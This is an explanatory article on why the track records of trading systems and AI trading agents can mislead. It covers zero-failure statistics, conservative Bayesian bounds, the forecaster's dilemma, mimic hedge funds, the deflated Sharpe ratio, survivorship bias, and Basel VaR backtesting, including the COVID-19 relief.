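The same clean record can yield bounds from 10% to 24%, and even the two priors meant to express ignorance disagree. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that with ten clean trials, other supposedly neutral priors can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They also note that such priors give even odds that the failure probability is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a product in use. They recommend stating what one knows and reporting the whole range of uncertainty instead of a single cautious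 number.

Some researchers had a personal reason to distrust cautious estimates. One had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three, which gives a high estimate of the false alarm rate, put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. Their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%. The high estimate of false alarms had made the danger to her look smaller. A trading desk could make the same mistake if it assumes the worst about false alarms and dismisses a reliable crash alarm the first time it goes off.

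### Assuming the worst about the prior

Few people could defend an exact prior for a trading system. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1%." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim under examination. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars.

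Suppose the claim is that the trading system's failure probability is at most 10%. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the belief at exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 10%, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. A system at 1% gets through ten episodes with probability 0.904, and one just above 10% with probability 0.349. Confidence in the claim after ten clean episodes is then

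0.8 × 0.904 / (0.8 × 0.904 + 0.2 × 0.349) = 91%.

To reach 95%, the system needs 17 clean episodes in total. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident in the 1% figure, it needs 31, and with 10% confidence it needs 54, compared with 29 in the calculation without a prior. Strong earlier evidence can therefore save years of waiting, but a sceptical assessor must wait longer than the simple formula suggests. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A RAND study had calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues got 69 million for an assessor with strong prior confidence and 476 million for one with weak confidence.

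Suppose no system of this kind could have a failure probability below 0.1%. With one failure in ten episodes, confidence in the claim falls from 91% to 9%, because under the least favourable prior, good systems are now so reliable that a failure would be almost inexplicable. If the assessor could show that good systems fail close to 1% of the time, the figure would be about 49%. An owner may reasonably find 9% too harsh, but the gap between the two figures shows how much any higher figure depends on assumptions.

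The method can also carry part of a record over to a new version. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the update made the system no worse. After ten clean episodes with the old version and none with the new, confidence in the claim is 79% instead of 91%. Reaching 95% takes 18 clean episodes with the new version. An assessor who ignored the old record and started out 80% confident in the new version would need 17, so an old record can't replace testing the update. Zhao and colleagues found a similar paradox for cars. They attribute it to the starting assumption, because "no worse than the old version" is weaker than direct confidence that the new version meets its target.

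*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) assumes direct confidence in both settings, and under that assumption the old record does help. In its example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 clean scenarios in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones. That ratio depends on the numbers chosen for the example. The paper also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work, so the ratio does not apply directly to a trading agent with a new model.

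All of this depends on where the initial 80% confidence comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest it might come from a separate safety system simple enough to verify by conventional methods. A trading firm could make a similar argument for a hard loss limit that runs outside the agent. It would be much harder to justify that confidence in the judgement of a language model that has never traded through a crash.

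### The limits of a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini examined how far failure-free operation can prove very high reliability. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for time t0 without failing has a probability of t0/(t0 + t) of running for a further time t without failing. A trading system that has run for five years without failing therefore has an 83% chance of getting through a sixth year and only a 50% chance of getting through another five.

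At the time, critical airliner systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer without prior knowledge would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion. Better statistical methods would not help, they argued, because the evidence does not exist. A short test can give that much assurance only to someone who was almost convinced before it started.

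Driverless cars have come closer than most software to a long enough track record because they accumulate thousands of hours of driving every day. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. That is short of the 275 million RAND calls for, even if nobody had died in a crash, and the miles cover several versions of the software. Trading systems can't build a record of market stress this quickly, because running a thousand agents through the same market crash only shows how they handle that one crash.

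Trading firms do not need the reliability of an airliner, but a clean record alone is not enough to establish a failure probability as low as 1% per episode. Littlewood and Strigini proposed instead designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

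## How can an accurate record still mislead?

An evaluator can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a long record, even if every entry is true. Someone who looks only at crises will favour systems that always behave as if a crisis were about to begin, while someone impressed by years of steady gains may favour systems whose large loss hasn't happened yet.

### Counting only the crises

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the danger of looking only at crises with a small simulation. Three forecasters predict a number, which one can think of as the size of tomorrow's market fall on a scale where the average day is 0 and only 5% of days exceed 1.64. Part of the number is predictable and the rest is chance, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. Another forecaster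 knows nothing and always predicts the average of 0. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5. Over 10,000 simulated cases, their average squared errors were:

| Forecaster | All cases | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst of the three, but on the most extreme outcomes the extremist wins.

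Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1. Outcomes that large usually combine a high predictable part with bad luck, and in this simulation the predictable part averages only about 0.7, a third of the total. The perfect forecaster is therefore too low by about 1.4 on those days, while the extremist, at about 3.2, is too high by only 1.1. The evaluator has picked days when chance pushed the outcome up, so an honest forecast was bound to be too low.

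The effect depends on how much of the outcome is chance. Lerch and colleagues found that when the outcome is mostly predictable, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases. Market crashes are presumably largely unpredictable, since traders who could see one coming would sell beforehand and make it happen sooner.

Forecasters have a reason to predict disasters if they know that people will check their work only after one happens. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody holds the forecast against him in good years, and when a crisis comes he gets television interviews and book sales. People who gave a sober estimate before a disaster can be punished for it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila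 earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

### The system that always holds cash

A trading system that never buys anything gets through every crash without a loss, so it will rank at or near the top if systems are judged only by their record in crashes.

Suppose that over ten years shares gain 1.2% in each of 114 ordinary months and lose 12% in each of six crash months, while cash earns 0.2% a month throughout. Suppose also that prices sometimes become unusually jumpy before a month begins. This warning comes before four of the six crashes, but also before 20 ordinary months. Three systems trade through the period:

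| System | Average return in crash months | $100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Always in cash | +0.2% | $127 |
| In cash after a warning, otherwise in shares | −3.9% | $249 |
| Always in shares | −12.0% | $181 |

The system that acts on the warning is the best of the three for its owner. It loses money in two crashes and needlessly sits out 20 good months, but still ends with almost twice as much as the system that always holds cash. An evaluator who sees only the six crash months would choose the one that always holds cash.

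An evaluator can only pick the days for a stress record afterwards, because nobody knows in the morning whether a share index will fall 4% by the evening. A record of those days shows how a system behaves in a crash, but not what that behaviour cost the owner on all the other days. Without that cost, an evaluator can't use the record to rank one system above another.

### Which remedies work for trades

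The simplest remedy is to score every period, including calm ones. This works unchanged in trading because an account has a return every month, whether or not the market crashes. The score then includes the cost of caution. In the example, the system that always held cash gave up a percentage point in each of 114 months.

That number depends on the mix of months behind it. If the ten years had included 12 crash months instead of six, the system that always held shares would have ended with $78, well below one that always held cash. A handful of episodes can't show how often crashes will come, so the owner can't know exactly what caution is worth. But the owner can ask how frequent crashes would have to be for the cautious system to come out ahead.

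Another remedy, which Tichy recommends for forecasts, is to group cases by what someone could have known beforehand. To check a forecaster who sometimes gives a 10% chance of crisis, an evaluator should collect all the years with that forecast and see whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them. Starting from the crisis years and looking up their forecasts brings the bias back. Lerch and colleagues likewise consider it safe to group by forecast but not by outcome.

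For a trading system, the evaluator can group results by conditions known before the market opens, such as high volatility, a scheduled central bank decision or a large fall the day before. In the example, the evaluator would compare the 24 months that followed a warning with the 96 that didn't. After a warning, shares lost 24% in total and cash gained 5%. Without one, shares gained 138% and cash 21%. Switching to cash after a warning and holding shares otherwise was the right policy in both groups, even with the false alarms included.

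Choosing days by the market conditions that preceded them misses some of the worst episodes, which give no warning. No sensible list of dangerous conditions would have included the day the Swiss National Bank dropped its cap on the franc. An evaluator therefore needs two lists. A list of days chosen by what happened in the market is useful for studying how systems behave in a crash. A list chosen by prior conditions, used together with the full run of returns, is the fairer basis for comparing systems.

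Statisticians have also found a way to give extreme outcomes more weight without rewarding alarmists. It relies on scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, a proper rule for yes-or-no events, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

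Suppose crashes happen on 5 days out of 100. An honest forecaster says 5% every day, and an alarmist says 60%. If the penalty is the squared error, the honest forecaster gets 0.90 on a crash day and the alarmist gets 0.16. On a calm day they get 0.0025 and 0.36. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster averages about 0.05 and the alarmist about 0.35. If the evaluator drops the calm days, or multiplies each penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome, the scoring rule is no longer proper, and a forecaster can get a lower penalty by exaggerating the risk.

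The weighted rules that Lerch and colleagues examine avoid this by keeping every day and weighting the forecast events instead. The forecaster states a probability for every possible size of fall. The evaluator computes a Brier score for the event "a fall of more than 4%", another for "more than 5%", and so on, then adds them up, leaving out the thresholds for small falls. A forecaster who gives a high chance of a 10% fall therefore gets a worse score on each calm day.

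In the simulation, a rule of this type restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters, with penalties of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the one who always predicts the average, and 0.575 for the extremist. The tiny gap between the first two suggests that weighting does little to help identify the better forecaster. In further simulations, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at this than tests based on ordinary ones. Weighting removes the reward for alarmist forecasts, but it doesn't give the evaluator more crashes to judge them by.

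Weighted scoring doesn't carry over directly to trades, because an order isn't a probability. When a system sells its shares, an evaluator can't tell whether it put the chance of a crash at 10% or 60%. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious remedy of this kind even for single-number forecasts. An owner could tell an LLM agent to write down the probability of a large fall before each trading day, and then score those probabilities. That would test the agent's forecasts, but its orders might not follow from them.

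The idea behind the weighting is still usable. Before looking at any results, an owner who cares more about large losses than small ones can choose a formula that reflects this, then apply it to every period. The natural logarithm of the account's value is one such formula. Ten losses of 5% lower it by 0.51, while a single loss of 50% lowers it by 0.69. Because the calm months stay in the total, the system that always holds cash gets no special advantage.

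### How to fake a smooth record

Scoring every period removes the advantage of permanent caution, but it strongly favors a system that makes money in nearly every period and, on rare occasions, loses everything. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how well a fund manager with no skill, whom they call a mimic, could do this way.

Suppose a skilled manager earns 4% a year more than a safe investment such as government bonds. The mimic has $100 and wants the same record. He sells 104 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if the share index is below a certain level on a certain day, and nothing otherwise. He picks a level low enough that each contract sells for 3.85 cents. The sales bring in $4, so he now holds $104. If the index is below that level on the day, he pays the buyers all $104 and the fund has nothing left. Otherwise, he keeps the $104 and reports a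 gain of 4%.

At a fair price, the chance of ruin is 3.85% a year and the chance of survival is 96.15%, which is 1/1.04. On average the mimic ends the year with 0.9615 × $104 = $100, so he has added nothing. The chance of surviving ten years in a row is

1/1.04^10 = 68%.

During those ten years his record is identical to the skilled manager's. Foster and Young prove that a mimic can match any series of returns above the benchmark with a probability of at least one divided by the product of those returns, each written as a growth factor like 1.04. The probability can be higher because they assume that buyers pay slightly more for such contracts than the odds justify, as people do for insurance. The mimic doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money.

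More years of data help little, because half of the mimics who add 4% a year would last more than 17 years. A statistical bound on the failure rate doesn't identify them either. Ten years without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26% a year, and theirs is below 4%.

A manager can earn high fees before a risky bet fails. In *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), a newspaper-style version of their argument, Foster and Young describe an imaginary manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and bets each year against an event with a 10% chance of happening. He charges the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of the money plus 20% of gains above a benchmark, and earns over $3 million in the first year "for doing absolutely nothing". The chance that the event never happens in the fund's five-year life is 59%.

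Foster and Young went through the usual proposals for stopping people like Oz and found that none of them worked:

- A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, has no effect on a fund that rises every year until it collapses.
- Delaying the bonus doesn't deter a patient mimic. One who adds 10% a year to a $100 million fund has a 39% chance of lasting ten years and collecting a bonus of about $112 million, so the delayed bonus is still worth about $43 million to him on average.
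- Making managers invest their own money also fails, since they can quietly make an offsetting bet elsewhere, and the fees attract them even if they can't.
- A fine for bad results requires a deposit. A deposit large enough to scare off mimics would also drive away skilled managers, who could earn more by investing that money for themselves.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. A later article in the *Journal of Finance*, *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, proposes contracts designed to remove the incentive to hide risks. These contracts target managers' motives, but an evaluator who has only a list of returns still can't tell whether a skilled manager produced it.

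A track record can mislead investors without anyone intending it to. Foster and Young point out that a manager may sincerely believe he has found a bargain, and that it makes little difference to investors whether he is fooling them or himself. With an AI trading system, nobody even needs to hold that belief. A developer who tries thousands of settings and keeps those with the steadiest gains may well end up with software that sells some form of insurance against crashes, because doing so makes money very steadily over most stretches of past data.

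### An option-selling fund in the 1990s

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, showed what such a record looks like with real prices. He invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated how it would have done from January 1992 to December 1999:

| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
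| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The Sharpe ratio, the most common measure of investment performance, divides the average return above the risk-free rate by volatility, which is how widely returns scatter around their average. By this measure the fund was twice as good as the market.

The fund only sold put options, which give the buyer the right to sell at a fixed price and so work as insurance against a fall. In December 1991, for example, with the index at 387, the fund sold puts that would cost it money only if the index was below 360 when they expired three months later. It wasn't, and the fund kept the whole premium. Each time old options expired, the fund could sell new ones with a fixed price about 7% below the market, which requires no forecast or skill.

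The fund went through one stress episode. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the fund lost 18.3% in one month and 16.2% in the next, a combined fall of nearly 32%, while the index fell 14%. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%. An evaluator in 1999 could have taken this as proof that the strategy survives crises, even though the index never lost more than 9% in a month during those eight years. On 19 October 1987, the index had fallen over 20% in a day, and a fund that had sold this much insurance using leverage might not have survived until the recovery.

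Lo doesn't object to the strategy itself. Companies that insure insurers against hurricanes also take on tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. They know roughly how bad the loss could be and hold reserves for it, while the investors in Lo's fund would see only the premiums.

### Why the Sharpe ratio misses this

Two trading systems can have the same Sharpe ratio but very different risks of a large loss. Suppose both trade once a month. The first is equally likely to gain 3% or lose 1%, while the second has a 99% chance of gaining 1.2% and a 1% chance of losing 18.9%. Both have an average return of 1% and a standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, of 2%, so their true Sharpe ratios are identical. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter, and many small swings can produce the same figure as one large loss.

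A real record can make the second system look even better, because the system has a 55% chance of going five years without its bad month. Its monthly returns would then all be the same, so its measured volatility would be zero and its Sharpe ratio infinite. The ratio, which should reflect the risk of that loss, is therefore highest when the loss hasn't happened yet. The mimic's record of 4% every year has an infinite Sharpe ratio for the same reason.

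Checking a fund's holdings would expose Capital Decimation Partners, since anyone who saw its list of options would recognise the trick. Lo therefore invented a second fund that holds no options. It buys more of a stock when the price falls and sells when the price rises, in amounts calculated to produce the same gains and losses as having sold a put. In one of its 500 stocks, the fund holds about 7,000 shares at a price of $40. Three weeks later the price is $36.50 and the fund has 33,000 shares, bought mostly with borrowed money. By the seventh week the price is back near $40 and the fund holds fewer than 6,000 shares.

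An investor who saw these positions would probably conclude that the manager likes bargains. The positions don't look like insurance, but if the price keeps falling, the fund keeps borrowing and buying. Robinhood has suggested that customers use an agent to buy after a sharp fall and sell after the recovery. That strategy is similar, though the loss would be smaller without the borrowing.

The evaluator therefore needs to see the system's positions, and also to know what it will do next as prices move and how much it would lose if they fell by 10%, 20% or 40% without a pause. Foster and Young suggested in 2007 that regulators could require managers to keep investors informed of this downside exposure, or that managers could guarantee a maximum loss. An owner of trading software can find out more than Lo's investors could, by feeding the program imaginary prices and seeing what it orders.

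### The best of many

A misleading record doesn't require hidden risk. If enough systems are running, some will have excellent records by luck.

By September 2026, 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts at Robinhood. If each customer's agent had a 50% chance of failing in each stress episode, and every outcome were independent, the chance of an agent getting through ten episodes without failing would be 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. About 146 agents would do so, and their owners could truthfully advertise that record, but about 73 of those agents would fail in the eleventh episode.

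Agents built on the same few models won't fail independently. This doesn't change the average number of perfect records, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. In the extreme case where all the agents behave identically, usually none has a perfect record, but once in 1,024 times all 150,000 do.

Sharpe ratios are subject to the same effect. Lo calculated the highest ratio to expect among funds with no skill, whose true ratios are all zero. Lo assumed that chance gives the measured ratios a standard deviation of 1, which is about what a one-year record produces. On average, the best of five such funds shows a ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 shows 2.04, which is higher than the option-selling fund's ratio.

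Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It starts from the best ratio that luck alone would produce among N independent attempts. An online explanation of the method, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), gives the formula as

SR0 = s × [(1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratios across the attempts, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(q) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability q. With s = 1, the formula gives 2.07 for N = 30, close to Lo's figure, and about 4.5 for N = 150,000.

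The observed ratio must then exceed SR0 instead of zero. To get a confidence level, the method divides the difference between the two ratios by its margin of error, which shrinks as the record gets longer and grows if the returns are lopsided or include extreme values.

Suppose a vendor tries 100 versions of a trading system on 60 months of past prices and shows a customer the best one, which has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.35, or about 1.2 a year. If it were the only version tried, and its returns followed a bell curve, the customer could be over 99% confident that its true ratio was above zero. But the best of 100 worthless versions would reach 0.33 on average by luck. If the customer tests the ratio against that figure instead of zero, the confidence drops to 57%.

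Even this figure can be misread. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five common errors, including treating a test result as the probability that an investment really works. That probability also depends on what share of similar strategies work. The same researchers' *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026) proposes a new standard for reporting the ratio.

The correction has two limits for trading agents. First, it requires the number of attempts, which usually only the vendor knows. According to CAIA, an association for professionals in alternative investments, Bailey and López de Prado regard this number as the key fact about a backtest, and almost no published backtest includes it. It is easy to lose count with an LLM agent, because each rewording of the instructions that somebody tested and dropped was an attempt. Second, near-copies count for less than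 independent attempts, so the vendor should report all the results and let the evaluator judge how different the versions were.

The method is also limited because it estimates lopsidedness from the returns in the record. If the large loss hasn't happened yet, the returns don't look lopsided, and the correction for extreme values can't account for it. Full reporting of trials can expose a lucky system but not a mimic, whose steady gains don't come from picking the best of many attempts. To detect a mimic, the evaluator needs the positions and the rules behind them.

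### The systems that are no longer there

Records also disappear, starting with the bad ones. Lo noted that few hedge fund databases kept the histories of funds that had closed, partly for legal reasons and partly because the databases' customers only wanted to know about funds they could still invest in.

Suppose 1,000 mimics each start a fund that adds 4% a year in the way Foster and Young describe, and that their bets are independent. After ten years, about 676 funds are left. A database of existing funds would accurately show an average gain of 4% a year above the safe rate and no losses, but it would omit the 324 funds that lost everything. Across all 1,000 funds, investors gained nothing over the safe rate, before fees.

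Trading agents can disappear more easily than hedge funds. A customer can disconnect an agent that lost most of the account, and a developer can withdraw a version that did badly in a crash and release a new one under the same name. A ranking of the agents available today would then include only those that did well in the last crash and those too new to have been in it.

Statistical methods can correct for missing funds, but it is better to keep every fund in the record. Foster and Young wanted hedge funds to register as soon as they were established and report their returns regularly from then on, so that managers couldn't wait for good returns before disclosing a fund. A similar register for trading agents would list each version before its first order and keep the entry after someone switches it off. Brokerages are well placed to keep this register because the orders of every connected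 agent pass through their systems, even if the agent's owner would rather not disclose it.

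## How do bank supervisors judge a risk model by its misses?

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have judged automated market models by counting their failures. Each day a bank's model, which doesn't itself trade, forecasts how much the bank's trading positions could lose by the next day, and the supervisor counts the days when the loss was larger than forecast. The scheme comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for its members to turn into law.

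### A forecast to check every day

Value at risk (VaR) is a forecast of the loss that a bank will exceed on only a stated share of days. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% means that the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million tomorrow, but it doesn't show how much more. In historical simulation, a common way to calculate VaR, a program applies each of the past year's daily price changes to today's positions, ranks the results and picks the loss that only 1% of them exceed.

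An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR, by however much.

Supervisors call this comparison "backtesting", but it differs from running a trading system on old data because the bank makes each forecast before the day it covers. The forecast can be compared with either of two losses. The hypothetical loss is what the previous evening's positions would have lost if nobody had traded since, and the actual loss includes the day's trading. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, counts exceptions for each loss and uses the higher number. A day with a missing forecast or result also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out the data for a bad day.

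### Green, yellow and red

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the test. Once a quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, which is about a year. A correct model at 99% produces 2.5 on average. The count puts the bank in a zone and sets a multiplier:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
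|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The bank multiplies its risk estimate by this number to get most of the capital it must hold against trading losses. Ten exceptions raise that part of the requirement by a third in either column. The newer multipliers apply to a different estimate, the average loss on the worst days of a stressed period, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Banks still count exceptions against VaR.

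The increases are meant to correct the VaR forecast. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If losses followed a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its VaR by about 13% to cover 99%, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, and the same calculation gives a multiplier of almost exactly 4.

The Basel Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but under its 1996 framework, supervisors are expected to raise the multiplier in the yellow zone (now called amber) unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic. The current standard also tests individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% confidence level must switch from its own model to a standard formula to set its capital.

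The newer scale has been the international standard since January 2023, but many large banks still use the old one. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have adopted the new market risk rules, the EU will apply them from January 2027, and Britain expects to apply them to internal models in 2028. In the United States, Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026) on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise its version by the end of the month.

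### How often the count misleads

If exceptions are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the chance of any count. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, one in 20.5%, two in 25.7%, three in 21.5% and four in 13.4%. That adds up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. The same calculation for worse models gives:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
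|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

These figures match the error tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A model that covers only 97% of days has three times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 13% of the time. If losses followed a bell curve, its VaR would be almost a fifth too low.

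Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone started at seven exceptions, a correct model would reach it only 1.4% of the time, but the 97% model would stay below it 37.5% of the time. The Committee used three zones because no single threshold kept both errors low.

Paul Kupiec proposed a more formal test in 1995. It compares the probability of the observed count under the promised exception rate with its probability under the rate that fits the record best. For x exceptions in T days and a promised rate p, the statistic is

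LR = −2 ln { [(1 − p)^(T−x) × p^x] / [(1 − x/T)^(T−x) × (x/T)^x] }.

If the model is correct and the record is long, LR roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With p = 0.01 and T = 250, six exceptions give LR = 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the model only if there are at least seven exceptions.

Kupiec's test also rejects a model with no exceptions (LR = 5.03), because that suggests its forecasts are too cautious. The traffic-light test doesn't penalize excess caution, since a bank that overstates its VaR already has to hold extra capital. But a correct model has an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions and a 1.4% chance of seven or more, so Kupiec's test wrongly rejects it about 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the nominal 5%. The test's chi-squared approximation is rough when the expected number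 of exceptions is only 2.5.

### Exceptions that come together

Both tests use only the total number of exceptions. As *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out, they don't distinguish exceptions spread over a year from the same number on consecutive days, though a run of unexpected losses can drain a bank's capital quickly. A run also shows that the model was slow to react. After the first large loss, a good model should raise its forecast enough that another exception is no more likely than usual.

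Peter Christoffersen added a test in 1998 for whether exceptions cluster. It compares how often an exception follows an exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. In a correct model, both rates are 1%. The evaluator adds the resulting statistic to Kupiec's. *Bayesian Analysis of Value-at-Risk with Product Partition Models* (2008) gives 5.99 as the threshold for the sum.

Kupiec's test accepts a model with six exceptions, whether or not they cluster. If no two fall on neighbouring days, the second statistic is 0.3 and the sum is 3.9, so the model passes the combined test. If all six fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year, five of the six are followed by another exception, the sum is about 42, and the model fails by a wide margin.

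The basic version uses only the previous day's result, so six exceptions on alternate days within two weeks would get the same passing score of 3.9 as six spread over the year. Later tests therefore use more of what the bank knew at the time, such as its exceptions over the past two weeks or the current level of volatility.

### March 2020

The COVID-19 crash produced exceptions at many banks at once. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 at nine systemically important American banks in the first quarter of 2020. That is 6.3 per bank, compared with an average of about 0.6 per quarter for a correct model. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, which covers a slightly different group, lists eight at Wells Fargo, seven each at JP Morgan and Bank of America, and none at BNY Mellon. On some days, losses were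 more than four times the VAR estimate.

The Dutch bank ABN Amro had six exceptions. Its multiplier rose from 3 to 3.5, and its capital charge for market risk rose by 57%, according to *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*. The higher multiplier alone would have raised the charge by only 17%. Most of the rest presumably came from higher risk estimates, which rise with volatility even if a bank has no exceptions.

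Supervisors feared that higher capital requirements would lead banks to cut lending and market making during the crisis. Rules that require more capital as losses grow are called procyclical, because they can deepen a downturn. Three large jurisdictions softened the penalty within weeks, each in a different way.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, let the multiplier rise but allowed banks to subtract the resulting increase from another charge. In an example from the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), a bank goes from four exceptions to ten. Its VaR-based requirement would rise from 1,000 to 1,333, while a separate charge of 400 would fall to 67, leaving the total at 1,400. That separate charge covers risks the VaR model leaves out, so it seems odd to reduce it while models are missing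 losses.

The European Central Bank did something similar. The multiplier for its banks includes a part that supervisors set by judgement. The ECB (2020) temporarily lowered this part to offset the increase from exceptions, so that banks could keep making markets.

Through September 2020, American supervisors let banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019. They needed more time to find the "root cause" of the exceptions, according to a bulletin reproduced in regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). Abboud and colleagues put the relief at $3.3 billion, or 9% of the market risk capital that banks would otherwise have needed. Supervisors then removed every exception from 6 to 27 March from the count. Goldman Sachs had six exceptions that quarter, but its multiplier did not rise above three until years later. *Wall Street giants rack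 up VAR breaches* reported that this was the first time it had done so in more than a decade.

The British relief ended on 30 September 2020. From then on, banks had to apply to exclude individual exceptions and show that flaws in their models had not caused them, as the PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) explains.

### Were the models at fault?

Abboud and colleagues, who were defending a decision by their own employer, the Federal Reserve, argue that the market caused the misses. The VIX, an index of expected share price volatility, jumped by 24.9 points on its worst day that March. During the 2007–2009 crisis, it rose by more than about 7 points on only 1% of days.

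They also ran simpler models on an equal mix of American shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best was a GARCH model, which raises its volatility estimate soon after a large price move. It was refitted every day and still had six exceptions in the quarter, about as many as the average bank, while historical simulation had nine.

This is good evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the available alternatives, but weaker evidence that they were sound. The GARCH model had nine exceptions when the researchers kept its settings from 2019, and 11 when they also fed it week-old data, so the quality of a model clearly mattered even in that market. The researchers concede that banks tend to overstate their VaR. That safety margin would have reduced the banks' exceptions in the crash, so they should have done better than a model without one.

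Another study of the same crisis weakens the Federal Reserve's defence further, and Chris Anderson co-wrote both the study and the defence. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that a trading desk's exceptions over the past ten business days and the level of the VIX predicted further exceptions. Past exceptions became a better predictor during the crisis. The VIX is public and the banks knew their own exceptions, so a complete model would already have used both.

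A more basic objection is that the relief leaves out the months that matter most, since a bank holds capital against trading losses to survive a month like March 2020. If supervisors remove the exceptions from such months, the count describes how the model does in ordinary markets, where few people doubted it. The 1996 framework provided for sudden market changes that cause many exceptions "for the same reason". Supervisors could treat these differently from ten separate failures, but this was intended only for the most extraordinary circumstances.

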